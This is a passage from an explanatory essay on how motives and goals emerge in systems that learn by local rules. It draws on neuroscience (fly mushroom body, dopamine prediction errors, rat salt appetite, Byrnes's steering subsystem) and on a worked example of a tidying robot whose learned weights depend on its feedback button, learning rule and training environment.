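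Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, and the two take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Machine learning researchers usually assume that mistakes are random and that better actions are more likely. This would rule out the explanation that a robot wants to avoid people but walks up to them every day by mistake. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If the robot can't see in the dark, for example, an observer who assumed random errors would conclude that it likes people by day and dislikes them in the evening.

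An experiment can reveal the robot's goal only if we also assume something about how it plans. Suppose someone turns on a lamp in the evening and the robot comes out to join the family. Most observers would conclude that it had wanted company all along, but a robot that wants to avoid people and plans badly in good light would do the same. To reject that explanation, we have to assume that better information generally helps a system reach its goals. This assumption is very plausible, which shows that an assumption can be modest and still be useful.

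The argument is also less damaging when the aim is only to predict a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that must choose a goal on a human's behalf, where choosing the opposite goal would be disastrous. The tidying robot's designers already know what they want and need to know what the robot will do. Explanations that all fit its behaviour in every situation give the same prediction.

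No one has observed a system in every situation, and predictions about new situations depend on what the observer thinks the system is trying to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in a new environment. The bounds assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, but even then an observer can infer only a limited amount from behaviour alone.

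### Whether knowing the learning rule helps

Knowing the learning rule and the wiring helps a lot with the tidying robot. Both weights started positive, and a press can only raise them. In this wiring a positive weight makes the robot seek the feature, so it can't have learned to avoid people, which rules out the second row of the table. The designers could also calculate the weights from a log of what was present at each press, without looking at them. The rule and the wiring together provide the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be derived from behaviour.

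With brains, neuroscientists first have to work out the rule, and evidence about the rule can be misleading. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, show that almost any learning process can look Hebbian if its weights also decay. For a single weight $w$, let $g$ be the average change due to learning and $\gamma w$ the amount lost to decay at each step. Once the weight has settled, the two must balance, so $g = \gamma w$. For an input $x$, the Hebbian change is proportional to $wx^2$. Their product is

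$$g \times wx^2 = \gamma w^2x^2,$$

which is positive unless the weight or the input is zero. The learning process and the Hebbian rule therefore push the weight in the same direction, even if the learning process makes no use of the Hebbian rule.

In larger networks, the argument gives only a positive correlation on average. Koplow and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a small network trained by gradient descent, the similarity rose from −0.10 without decay to 0.59 with the strongest decay they report. In a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it rose from 0.00 to 0.88. They also replaced the learning signal with the output of a random network, which couldn't teach the system anything useful. The similarity still rose from 0.00 to 0.50 in the small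 network, but only to 0.09 in the transformer.

Adding noise to the weights instead made gradient descent look anti-Hebbian. In bigger networks, some layers also became more anti-Hebbian as decay increased, which the theory doesn't explain. The results show that a neuroscientist who sees synapses strengthen when both neurons are active can't conclude from this that the brain has no global objective, but they don't show that brains use gradient descent.

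Inferring a network's plasticity rule from what the network can do is also unreliable. *Memory by a Thousand Rules* (Confavreux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many different plasticity rules can give a network the same memory function. Since one rule can also produce either crawling or wheel-turning, depending on the robot's surroundings, neither the rule nor the behaviour determines the other. The tidying robot's goal could be inferred because the rule, the wiring and the training history were all available.

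### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Designers can usually look inside an artificial system, which can show whether an odd action came from an odd goal or a mistaken belief.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. Its choices got worse on larger grids and with more obstacles. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

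A further experiment added a useless key to some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had some drive to collect keys or wrongly believed that it needed this one.

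To find out what the model had represented internally, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be reasonable on the model's map, in which case the error is in its beliefs, not its goal.

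A map is not a goal. To find goals, researchers can train a classifier on the internal activity of systems they have already labelled as more or less goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a version that labels systems by whether their training loss was sparse or dense, meaning roughly whether feedback was rare or frequent. That method can't be used on a system that never had a loss.

Small systems that learn by local rules can be easier to interpret. The tidying robot has two weights with known meanings, and the one for people is larger. These weights are easy to interpret because the robot is small and its inputs were labelled by hand. In a large network with a local rule, each weight would connect units with no obvious meaning, and the weights would be about as hard to interpret as those in any other large network.

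Inferring a goal from internal evidence also requires assumptions. If a robot stores a value for each option and always picks the highest, one could still claim that its goal is to pick the lowest and that it fails every time. Ruling this out only requires assuming that a mechanism that reliably picks the highest value is working properly, which is much easier to accept than a general theory of rationality.

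### When there is no single goal

All these methods look for a goal that stays the same while circumstances change, and some systems, such as people, may not have one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

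Sometimes a broader goal explains the variation. Rats that normally avoid a very salty taste will seek it when they are short of salt, which makes sense if they have a stable goal of getting enough salt. But an observer can fit a single goal to any behaviour by adding enough conditions, until it becomes the goal of doing exactly what the system does. A condition is worth adding only if it also predicts behaviour in situations that the observer didn't use to find it.

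Systems that learn by local rules may be especially prone to such inconsistency. They have no single loss as a common measure, so nothing in their rules makes the preferences learned in one situation agree with those learned in another.

For example, suppose the designers give the tidying robot separate connections for each room. In the kitchen, people thank it mostly for keeping them company, and it ends up with weights of 0.67 for people and 0.16 for socks. In the living room, they thank it for tidying, often by phone, and it ends up with weights of 0.16 for people and 0.46 for socks. No single ranking of people and socks fits both rooms. The robot can still pass every test for a learned goal within each room, so the designers would have to compare its behaviour with their purpose in each room. If they tested it only in the living room, they would conclude that it had learned to tidy.

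## How animal brains steer local learning

Animals' synapses also change by local rules, so animals could easily have ended up with motives that vary from room to room, like the tidying robot that seeks company in the kitchen and socks in the living room. Yet anyone who keeps rats can predict fairly well that a new rat will seek food when hungry, seek water when thirsty, and avoid electric shocks. Animals are therefore the main evidence that systems that learn by local rules can acquire stable motives. They seem to acquire them because innate circuits, which learning barely changes, control when and where the local rules act.

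### The fly's mushroom body

Biologists can trace this in most detail in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which has only about 100,000 neurons. In a typical experiment, a fly smells an odour while it gets sugar or an electric shock, and later chooses between two arms of a maze, one containing that odour. The memory forms in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes the process step by step.

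Signals from the fly's smell receptors pass through 51 relay stations and reach about 2,000 *Kenyon cells* in the mushroom body. A Kenyon cell fires only if several of its inputs are active together, and an inhibitory neuron dampens all of the Kenyon cells, so few respond to any one odour. In one set of experiments, odours activated an average of 59% of relay neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells.

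The fibres of the Kenyon cells run side by side through 15 compartments. Each compartment has its own output neurons, which push the fly towards or away from what it smells, and its own dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons that respond to reward release dopamine in compartments whose outputs drive avoidance, and those that respond to punishment release it in compartments whose outputs drive approach.

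When an odour and dopamine arrive together, the connections from the active Kenyon cells to that compartment's output weaken. In a simplified form,

$$\Delta w_{ic} = -\eta\, x_i\, m_c,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of Kenyon cell $i$ and $m_c$ is the amount of dopamine in compartment $c$. This is a local rule with a gating signal, but the activity of the output neuron doesn't appear in it. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, a review of 25 years of models of the mushroom body, objects to the common habit of calling such rules Hebbian or anti-Hebbian for that reason.

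Suppose an odour activates 120 of a fly's Kenyon cells, and each cell connects with strength 1 to both an approach output and an avoidance output. Each output receives 120, so the fly has no preference. If the fly then gets sugar, reward dopamine enters the avoidance compartment and, say, halves the active connections there. The next time the fly smells this odour, approach receives 120 and avoidance receives 60, so the fly heads for the odour. A shock would have weakened the approach connections instead.

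The memory is specific because each odour activates few Kenyon cells. A second odour that activates a random 120 cells shares about seven of them with the first, so it gains only 6% of the learned attraction. If each odour activated 59% of the Kenyon cells, the second odour would gain 59%. As this predicts, flies get worse at telling similar odours apart when experimenters remove the inhibition that keeps the activity sparse.

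Nothing in this circuit computes how well the fly is doing overall. The weakening stays in the compartment that received the dopamine. Subtracting avoidance from approach gives a single number for each odour, but that number only describes what the fly is inclined to do. Reward raises it and punishment lowers it, so it isn't a score that learning consistently improves.

The output neurons affect behaviour even in untrained flies. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) genetically altered flies so that red light would activate particular output neurons. They put about twenty untrained flies at a time in a dark, round arena with no odour and lit two of its four quarters. The flies gathered in the lit quarters or left them, depending on which output neurons the light activated.

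Other neurons turn this balance into movement. *Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement* identifies a cluster of cells that makes a fly turn upwind, which usually brings it closer to the source of an odour. Some mushroom body outputs excite the cluster and others inhibit it. After a fly learns to associate an odour with sugar, an inhibiting output responds less to that odour, so the cluster responds more.

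The connections from the relay neurons to the Kenyon cells are mostly random and differ from fly to fly, so we can't predict which cells will respond to an odour. But the routes from sugar to reward dopamine, and from each compartment to approach or avoidance, are much the same in every fly. We can therefore predict a fly's motives but not the contents of its memory.

This arrangement wouldn't have stopped the tidying robot from becoming attached to people. Separate compartments keep reward apart from punishment, but dopamine reaches every Kenyon cell fibre in its compartment, so any odour present when the fly gets sugar becomes attractive, even if it had nothing to do with the sugar.

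The equation is also only a first approximation. If the dopamine comes shortly before the odour instead of after it, the connections strengthen. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that even with the usual timing, activity increases at some of a cell's contacts and decreases at others, depending on how strongly each initially responded.

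### Dopamine as a prediction error

Taken literally, the simple rule would weaken every connection to zero after enough sugar and shocks. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, let connections recover when dopamine is low. They also propose that the fly's dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward the fly gets and the reward it expects. If so, learning stops once the expectation is correct.

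The idea comes from research on mammals. Suppose an animal's brain assigns each situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, an estimate of the reward still to come. The *reward prediction error* at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This is the same error that drives temporal-difference learning in machines. A positive error raises the value of the situation the animal was just in, and a negative error lowers it.

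Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the juice is unexpected, so the error when it arrives is 1. After many repetitions the tone has a value of 1, so the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0. The tone now produces an error of 1, because it comes without warning and raises the value from 0 to 1. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error when it was due is −1.

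In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave almost exactly like this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share at 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded, and also describes evidence that the signal causes learning. If a rat already expects food after one cue, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise, an effect called *blocking*. When experimenters activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

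If one such error reached every plastic synapse in the brain, the usual definitions of alignment would nearly fit animals. The innate reward $r$ would be the objective, and one could compare an animal's learned goals with it. So it matters a lot whether dopamine carries a single error.

Dopamine probably doesn't signal reward prediction errors in the same way throughout the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that this signal is clearest in one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the ventral striatum, and that many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Even in that pathway, dopamine can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The basic formula for reward prediction error doesn't predict this, although a modified version can. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational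 domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value.

The speed of learning is another problem, because in standard models the modeller is free to choose how much an animal learns from each reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The 60-second group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the 600-second group only 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Learning per trial also increased in proportion to the time between trials when the experiment used electric shocks. Burke and colleagues explain this relationship with a model in which each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it.

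The evidence that flies learn from prediction errors is mixed. Experimenters who looked for blocking with pairs of odours didn't find it, although Bennett and colleagues show in simulations that a fly could learn this way without showing blocking. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* presents evidence that how flies divide their choices between odours depends on the reward they expect, but doesn't establish how the brain calculates that expectation.

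Webb thinks the prediction-error theory may distort how researchers see the mushroom body. One of her examples is *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, which uses gradient descent to tune the wiring of a simulated mushroom body until it can learn a set of tasks by its own local rule. The resulting dopamine neurons respond to many different things. Their combined activity can be read as a prediction error, but the variety seems to matter for how well the circuit works, and tuning it for a different task produces different signals. An explicit objective shaped the simulated circuit, much as natural selection shaped the real one, but the circuit doesn't use that objective when it learns. In real flies, it is easy to confuse what shaped the circuit with what the circuit uses to learn.

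### A teaching signal without value

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports the clearest case of a dopamine signal unrelated to reward. Mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a short burst of overlapping tones. They could then get a reward at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, or on the other side if most were high.

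Greenstreet and colleagues studied the tail of the striatum, the back part of a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. When they temporarily silenced this region in trained mice, the mice did worse at their task. Mice that lost the region before training learned more slowly and never became as good at the task. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply this region had the same effect, and did not change how fast the mice moved.

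The team then used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine as the mice learned. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It didn't respond to the sounds or change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

Nor was it simply a signal of movement, because it shrank as the mice learned, even after the team allowed for changes in how they moved. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had made the last time it heard the same sound. When the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, it grew again. All of this fits an *action prediction error*,

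$$e = a - p,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the mouse takes an action and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is how strongly the sound predicted that action. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.5. Once the strength is 0.9, the same turn gives an error of only 0.1.

To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as mice left the central port on trials where the sounds favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that opposite side. The light didn't change the choice on the trial when it came on, so it wasn't directly making them turn. It had no effect if it came later, when the mouse found out whether it had won a reward, and mice didn't seek out or avoid places where they received it. The extra dopamine strengthened the link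 between a sound and an action without making anything more desirable.

A system that learns only in this way can't find out which port pays. Suppose a mouse turns left after a certain sound with probability $p$, and the system predicts exactly that. The average error is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)(0-p) = 0,$$

so on average nothing changes, whether turning left is right or wrong. In the team's simulations, a system with only action prediction errors never learned the task. One with only reward prediction errors did, and one with both learned faster. The reward-driven part discovered the right action, and the other part then copied it.

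The mice seem to have gone through the same handover. Silencing the output neurons of the tail had little effect early in training, and the effect grew steadily once a mouse was choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. But dopamine in this region also responds to threats such as loud noises, and nobody knows yet how the two signals share the region, though they may come from different groups of dopamine neurons.

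A brain that learns this way can go on doing something after the reason for doing it has gone. Greenstreet and colleagues cite experiments in which associations of this kind, in the corresponding region of primate brains, lasted more than 100 days without reward. This helps explain why learned behaviour can be so stable, but stability of this sort protects bad habits as well as good ones. (The gradual fading of a response that no longer earns a reward, called extinction, is a separate process.)

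### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Motives can also change at once, without any new learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with three metal levers. Whenever the first lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube put a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. Rats find this solution disgusting, as it is about three times as salty as seawater. The second lever was followed by a sugar solution, and the third by nothing.

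The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that made them salt-deficient, a state they had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without salt or sugar.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third one. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they licked the way rats do when they like something. A few days after their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever was much less attractive to them.

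Stored reward values can't explain this. Every pairing before the test had given the salt lever a negative value. In the prediction-error formula, that value changes only when an outcome turns out better or worse than expected, and no salt had followed the lever since the injections. A rat acting on stored values would have avoided the lever and come to like it only gradually, after tasting salt in its new state.

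The rats must therefore have stored the fact that the lever meant salt separately from how much salt was worth. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the brain computes a cue's pull afresh each time it appears:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the value learned in the past and $\kappa$ represents the current state of the body. When the animal learned the value, $\kappa$ was 1, so its logarithm was 0. If the learned value is −2, nothing else follows, and $\kappa$ rises to 100, the pull becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6.

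The factor has to be specific to salt, since a general boost would have affected the other levers too. *Reward Bases* does this by keeping a separate learned value for each type of reward and weighting each value by bodily need. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0, and the sugar lever has the reverse. With weights of −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, the rat avoids the salt lever and seeks the sugar lever. If salt deficiency changes the salt weight to 1, the rat seeks both levers without any change in the learned values.

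Other experiments suggest that the change can also be a decrease. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat until they were full. The dopamine released by a food cue fell quickly, without any new pairing of the cue with food.

It is less certain that dopamine causes the change in the salt experiment. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found much more activity in dopamine-related areas when the lever appeared during salt deficiency, but this is only a correlation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, did not reduce salt appetite. The instant change also seems to require a distinctive cue. In earlier studies, rats newly short of salt often had to taste it again before they would repeat an action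 that had once produced it.

Someone who had frozen the rats' synapses and tested the rats for weeks in their normal state would have concluded that they wanted to avoid salt. That conclusion would have fit everything the rats had ever done but led to the wrong prediction for the next morning. A physiologist could have predicted correctly by knowing about the innate response to salt deficiency.

### Innate signals and human motives

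Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, extends this picture to the whole brain. His *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and goosebumps, and sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

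Byrnes compares people with squirrels to argue that human motives trace back to innate signals. Both have a cortex that learns in roughly the same way, yet squirrels come to care about burying nuts and people about status. If the learning is similar, the difference must come largely from what directs it. Byrnes proposes that the human brainstem rewards social success and the squirrel's rewards storing food, though he admits this is oversimplified. He also bases his definitions of inner and outer alignment on this division between the cortex that learns and the brainstem that directs it.

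The squirrel comparison is inconclusive, because squirrels and people also differ in their bodies and surroundings. In Der and Martius's experiments, changing only a robot's body or surroundings was enough to change its behavior from crawling to wheel-turning. But a body alone doesn't explain why a rat seeks a salty lever one day and flees from it on another. An innate signal is clearly part of the explanation there.

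The Steering Subsystem can't contain a reward for getting out of debt, because debt is a learned concept and the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent it. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that parts of the Learning Subsystem, which he calls *Thought Assessors*, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter from the brain's own activity will eventually respond to more abstract situations of the same sort, such as an awkward moment between friends, connecting the old reflex to new ideas. An explicit goal like paying off a loan would be learned through many interactions of this kind, building on innate reactions.

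The neuroscientist David Linden regards the brain's two sets of sensory circuits as clumsy design. Byrnes replies that both are necessary, because an innate fear of looming shapes needs a detector whose location the genome can specify, and a learned visual cortex doesn't provide one. Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems may remind some readers of the "triune brain", a discredited theory of a reptilian brain with newer layers on top. He agrees that the theory is wrong, and says that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but doesn't share Byrnes's view that AI built on this plan could cause catastrophic accidents.

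The claim about learning from scratch is the most disputed part. The alternative is that evolution also built specific knowledge into the cortex, such as some grasp of faces or objects at birth. Byrnes still allows for innate learning algorithms and an innate large-scale layout, and he thinks newborns attend to faces because of a mechanism in the brainstem.

Evidence from flies suggests that the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Byrnes considers the mushroom body a relative of the human cortex, and its input wiring is mostly random, as his theory predicts. But Parnas and colleagues note that some relay channels have more connections to Kenyon cells than chance would produce, and that certain food-related channels tend to converge on the same cells. This learning system therefore starts with a slight bias towards what matters to flies.

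The essay in *Asterisk* cites a 2023 mouse study that found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where complicated innate machinery should be if Byrnes is right. It also says that the details are far from validated and that Thought Assessors remain a hypothesis. The general claim that innate signals direct learning has much better support than his account of how those signals reach abstract ideas.

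### Whether brains have objective functions

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argue that neuroscientists should describe brains by the three things engineers specify for an artificial neural network: objective functions, learning rules and architecture. They argue that cataloguing what individual neurons respond to is unlikely to explain a large network.

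This is a sensible research strategy, but as-if objectives are easy to construct, so describing a brain by one is worthwhile only if the description predicts something new. An objective function that gave each taste a fixed value would have predicted the wrong result in the salt experiment. Including the body's need for salt would have corrected the prediction, but the researchers would have had to know about that need already.

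The essay in *Asterisk* takes a position between the two. Its writer has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. Such a brain is closer to the fly's, with its separate dopamine signals, than to a network with one loss. This view also weakens the case that animals are systems without objectives. No single number guides all of an animal's learning, but innate signals that mark things as food or as painful function partly as a written objective, encoded in the genome. Animals show that local learning can produce reliable motives when something like these signals directs it, but they are not evidence that it would do so without direction.

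### What engineers can't copy

Natural selection tuned the innate signals over hundreds of millions of years. A fly whose sugar neurons reached the wrong compartments would have learned to avoid food and left few descendants. The designers of a tidying robot can copy the general arrangement, with separate gating signals for different needs, but they would have to find out for themselves which signals lead to the motives they want, because the signals in animals were selected for survival and reproduction rather than tidying.

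Even after this tuning, the signals fail, and addiction is the best-known case. Dudhabhate and Costa mention one explanation, which they stress is still in dispute. The prediction error for an ordinary reward shrinks to zero as the animal comes to expect it. A drug that raises dopamine directly could keep the error positive however much the user expects, so the drug's value would rise with every dose. If each dose produced an error of at least 0.5, and learning added a tenth of the error each time, a hundred doses would add at least 5 to the drug's value, and further doses would keep raising it.

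Robinson and Berridge put more weight on the state of the brain when a person meets a cue. If a change of state can make a rat want something it has only ever found disgusting, they argue, a similar change caused by drugs could make cues for an already pleasant experience almost irresistible, and could even make people want a drug they know will be unpleasant. On this view, addiction is more than an exaggerated memory of pleasure, because wanting can grow without a matching increase in enjoyment.

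In both accounts, something triggers or amplifies the signal without providing what the signal evolved to detect. The same fault could occur in the tidying robot if its "thank you" button got stuck and registered a press every second. The weight for any feature that stayed in view would then climb from 0.1 to its cap of 1 in 25 seconds, giving the robot a drive as strong as any it could learn from months of real thanks.

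## Specifying goals without a loss function

The designers of the tidying robot don't write a loss function, but they decide what the button does, how the connections start out, which homes the robot trains in and which learning rule it follows. These choices all affect what the robot ends up seeking. Some also reintroduce an objective into training, although that objective may have little to do with tidying.

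### Ten presses of the button

Suppose, for simplicity, that each press adds a fixed 0.1 to the weight of every feature present. The weights for people and socks both start at zero and have no cap. The person presses the button ten times. Someone is nearby for all ten presses, and a sock has just reached the basket for eight of them. The weight for people ends at 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and the weight for socks at 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the robot seeks people more than tidiness.

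The gating signal lets the person decide exactly when the robot learns. It carries no information about why the person pressed, so each weight records only how often its feature was present at a press. Something that is always in the room will get a larger weight than the thing the person was grateful for.

If nothing the robot does can change these presses, the average change per press is 0.1 for people and 0.08 for socks, wherever the weights are. That is the gradient of

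$$0.1\,w_{\text{person}} + 0.08\,w_{\text{sock}},$$

a tilted plane with no highest point. The rule climbs it forever, and no setting of the weights is best.

This description generally fails once the robot's behaviour affects the presses. Suppose the robot earns $10\,w_{\text{sock}}$ presses a day for socks and two for other things, always with a person nearby. The daily changes are then

$$F_{\text{sock}} = w_{\text{sock}}, \qquad F_{\text{person}} = w_{\text{sock}} + 0.2.$$

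A higher sock weight speeds up learning about people, but a higher person weight doesn't affect learning about socks. The cross-derivatives are 1 and 0, and because they differ, the rule no longer follows the gradient of any function.

### Learning from presses that don't come

The original rule ignores all the times when a person was nearby and didn't press. A rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 makes use of them. They wanted to explain how animals learn which cues predict food or shocks, and in particular the blocking effect. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives a simplified version:

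$$\hat r = \sum_d w_d\,x_d, \qquad \Delta w_d = \eta\,x_d\,(r - \hat r).$$

For the robot, $r$ is 1 if the person presses during an episode and 0 if not, $x_d$ is 1 if feature $d$ is present, and $\hat r$ is the predicted press. The gating signal is now $r - \hat r$.

Suppose the rate is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. At the first press for a sock, the error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. At the second press, the prediction is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so both rise to 0.18. If the person then walks past without pressing, the prediction is 0.18 and the error is −0.18. The person weight falls to 0.162, and the sock weight stays at 0.18 because no sock was involved.

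Changing the signal isn't enough on its own, and with the original ten presses it makes the robot worse. A person was nearby each time, so "person nearby" predicts every press. If the robot goes through the ten episodes many times, the person weight settles at 1 and the sock weight at 0.

If we now add ten episodes in which a person is nearby, no sock reaches the basket and nobody presses, there are twelve episodes with a person and no sock, and two of them include a press. The best prediction from a person alone is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17. The eight episodes with both features all include a press, so the two weights should add up to 1. That leaves about 0.83 for socks, so most of the credit has moved to the sock. We can skip the step-by-step simulation because, as *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* explains, rules of this kind end up at, or fluctuate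 around, the weights with the smallest total squared error.

It moves that far because the two connections share one error. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes this shared error as Rescorla and Wagner's small but critical change to an earlier equation, in which each cue had its own error. With separate errors, each weight would settle at the fraction of its feature's episodes that included a press, which is 0.5 for people and 1.0 for socks, so the robot would still put a good deal of effort into company.

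The Rescorla–Wagner rule also reintroduces an objective. It is exactly gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(r - \hat r)^2$, because the slope of $L$ with respect to $w_d$ is $-x_d(r - \hat r)$. But $L$ measures how well the robot predicts presses. The robot that saw only the ten presses has a perfect loss of zero and no drive to pick up socks.

Using predictions as drives has other odd effects. Suppose the robot also clears away dishes, and separate training has brought the weights for socks and dishes to 1 each. If it does both jobs and gets a single press, the prediction was 2, so the error is −1 and both drives weaken, even though the person was pleased. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla demonstrated this effect, called *overexpectation*. Weights can also become negative. If people reliably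 press for socks except when they have a visitor, the "visitor" weight moves towards −1 and the robot learns to avoid visitors, which could not have happened under the original rule.

As a theory of how animals learn, the rule has well-known gaps. An animal that has met a cue many times with no reward is slower to learn about it later, but the rule implies no such delay, because the predicted and actual rewards were both zero. Dudhabhate and Costa add that the rule does not represent time, so it applies only to experiments divided into trials. Neither gap matters much to someone building a robot, because they can choose the robot's learning rule.

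Another method takes less computation because it needs no prediction from the weights. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), simulated agents learn by a Hebbian rule whose gating signal is the reward minus its running average. Over the robot's twenty episodes the average is 0.5, so the signal is +0.5 with a press and −0.5 without one. A person is present at all twenty, so the changes to the person weight cancel. Socks are present only at eight of the presses, so the sock weight gains 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The signal separates the sock from the person here, but the sock weight keeps growing as long as the pattern lasts. With the original ten presses alone, the average would reach 1 and learning would stop.

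### Starting weights and training homes

Designers can also build in a preference. If they fix the sock weight at 1 and the person weight at 0, the robot will keep tidying however much time it spends with people. They can do this only because the robot has an input labelled "sock put in basket". With these weights fixed, the robot could never learn that its owners care more about the dishes.

A compromise is to let the weights change within limits. The chess-playing agents in *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) inherit their weights and adjust them during each game. No weight may move more than 0.3 from its inherited value, and after every update the rule pulls it back by 1% of the distance. These limits are meant to keep learning stable and temporary, but they would also give the tidying robot a guarantee. If the sock weight starts at 0.8 and the person weight at 0.1, the sock weight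 can't fall below 0.5 and the person weight can't rise above 0.4, so no sequence of presses can make the robot prefer people. If the presses stop but the pull continues, about a third of any drift is left after 100 updates.

The guarantee depends on each weight having a clear meaning. In a large network, a unit with 100 active inputs can change its output by 30 if every weight drifts by 0.3 in the same direction, so limits on single weights do little to constrain behaviour. Wiring can still specify something more abstract than a preference, as a few negative numbers did in the six-legged robot's inverse model.

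The training environment determines which features the robot encounters together and which separately. Adding ten episodes without a press changed that environment and helped the robot more than the new learning rule did. But features that never vary separately remain a problem. If all the socks in training are white, the weights for "white object" and "sock" change identically, and each ends up with half of the 0.83. The robot then has a moderately strong drive towards white things, much like the agent in the maze that learned to look for red. To determine the weights of twenty features, the designers must first think of those features and then provide at least twenty kinds of episode.

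Choosing an environment doesn't by itself create an objective. But designers who try several environments and keep the one that produces the tidiest robot are using tidiness as a score and optimising for it, though slowly.

### Evolving the learning rule

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, automated that kind of selection and applied it to the learning rule. Each connection in their networks follows

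$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,x\,y + B\,x + C\,y + D),$$

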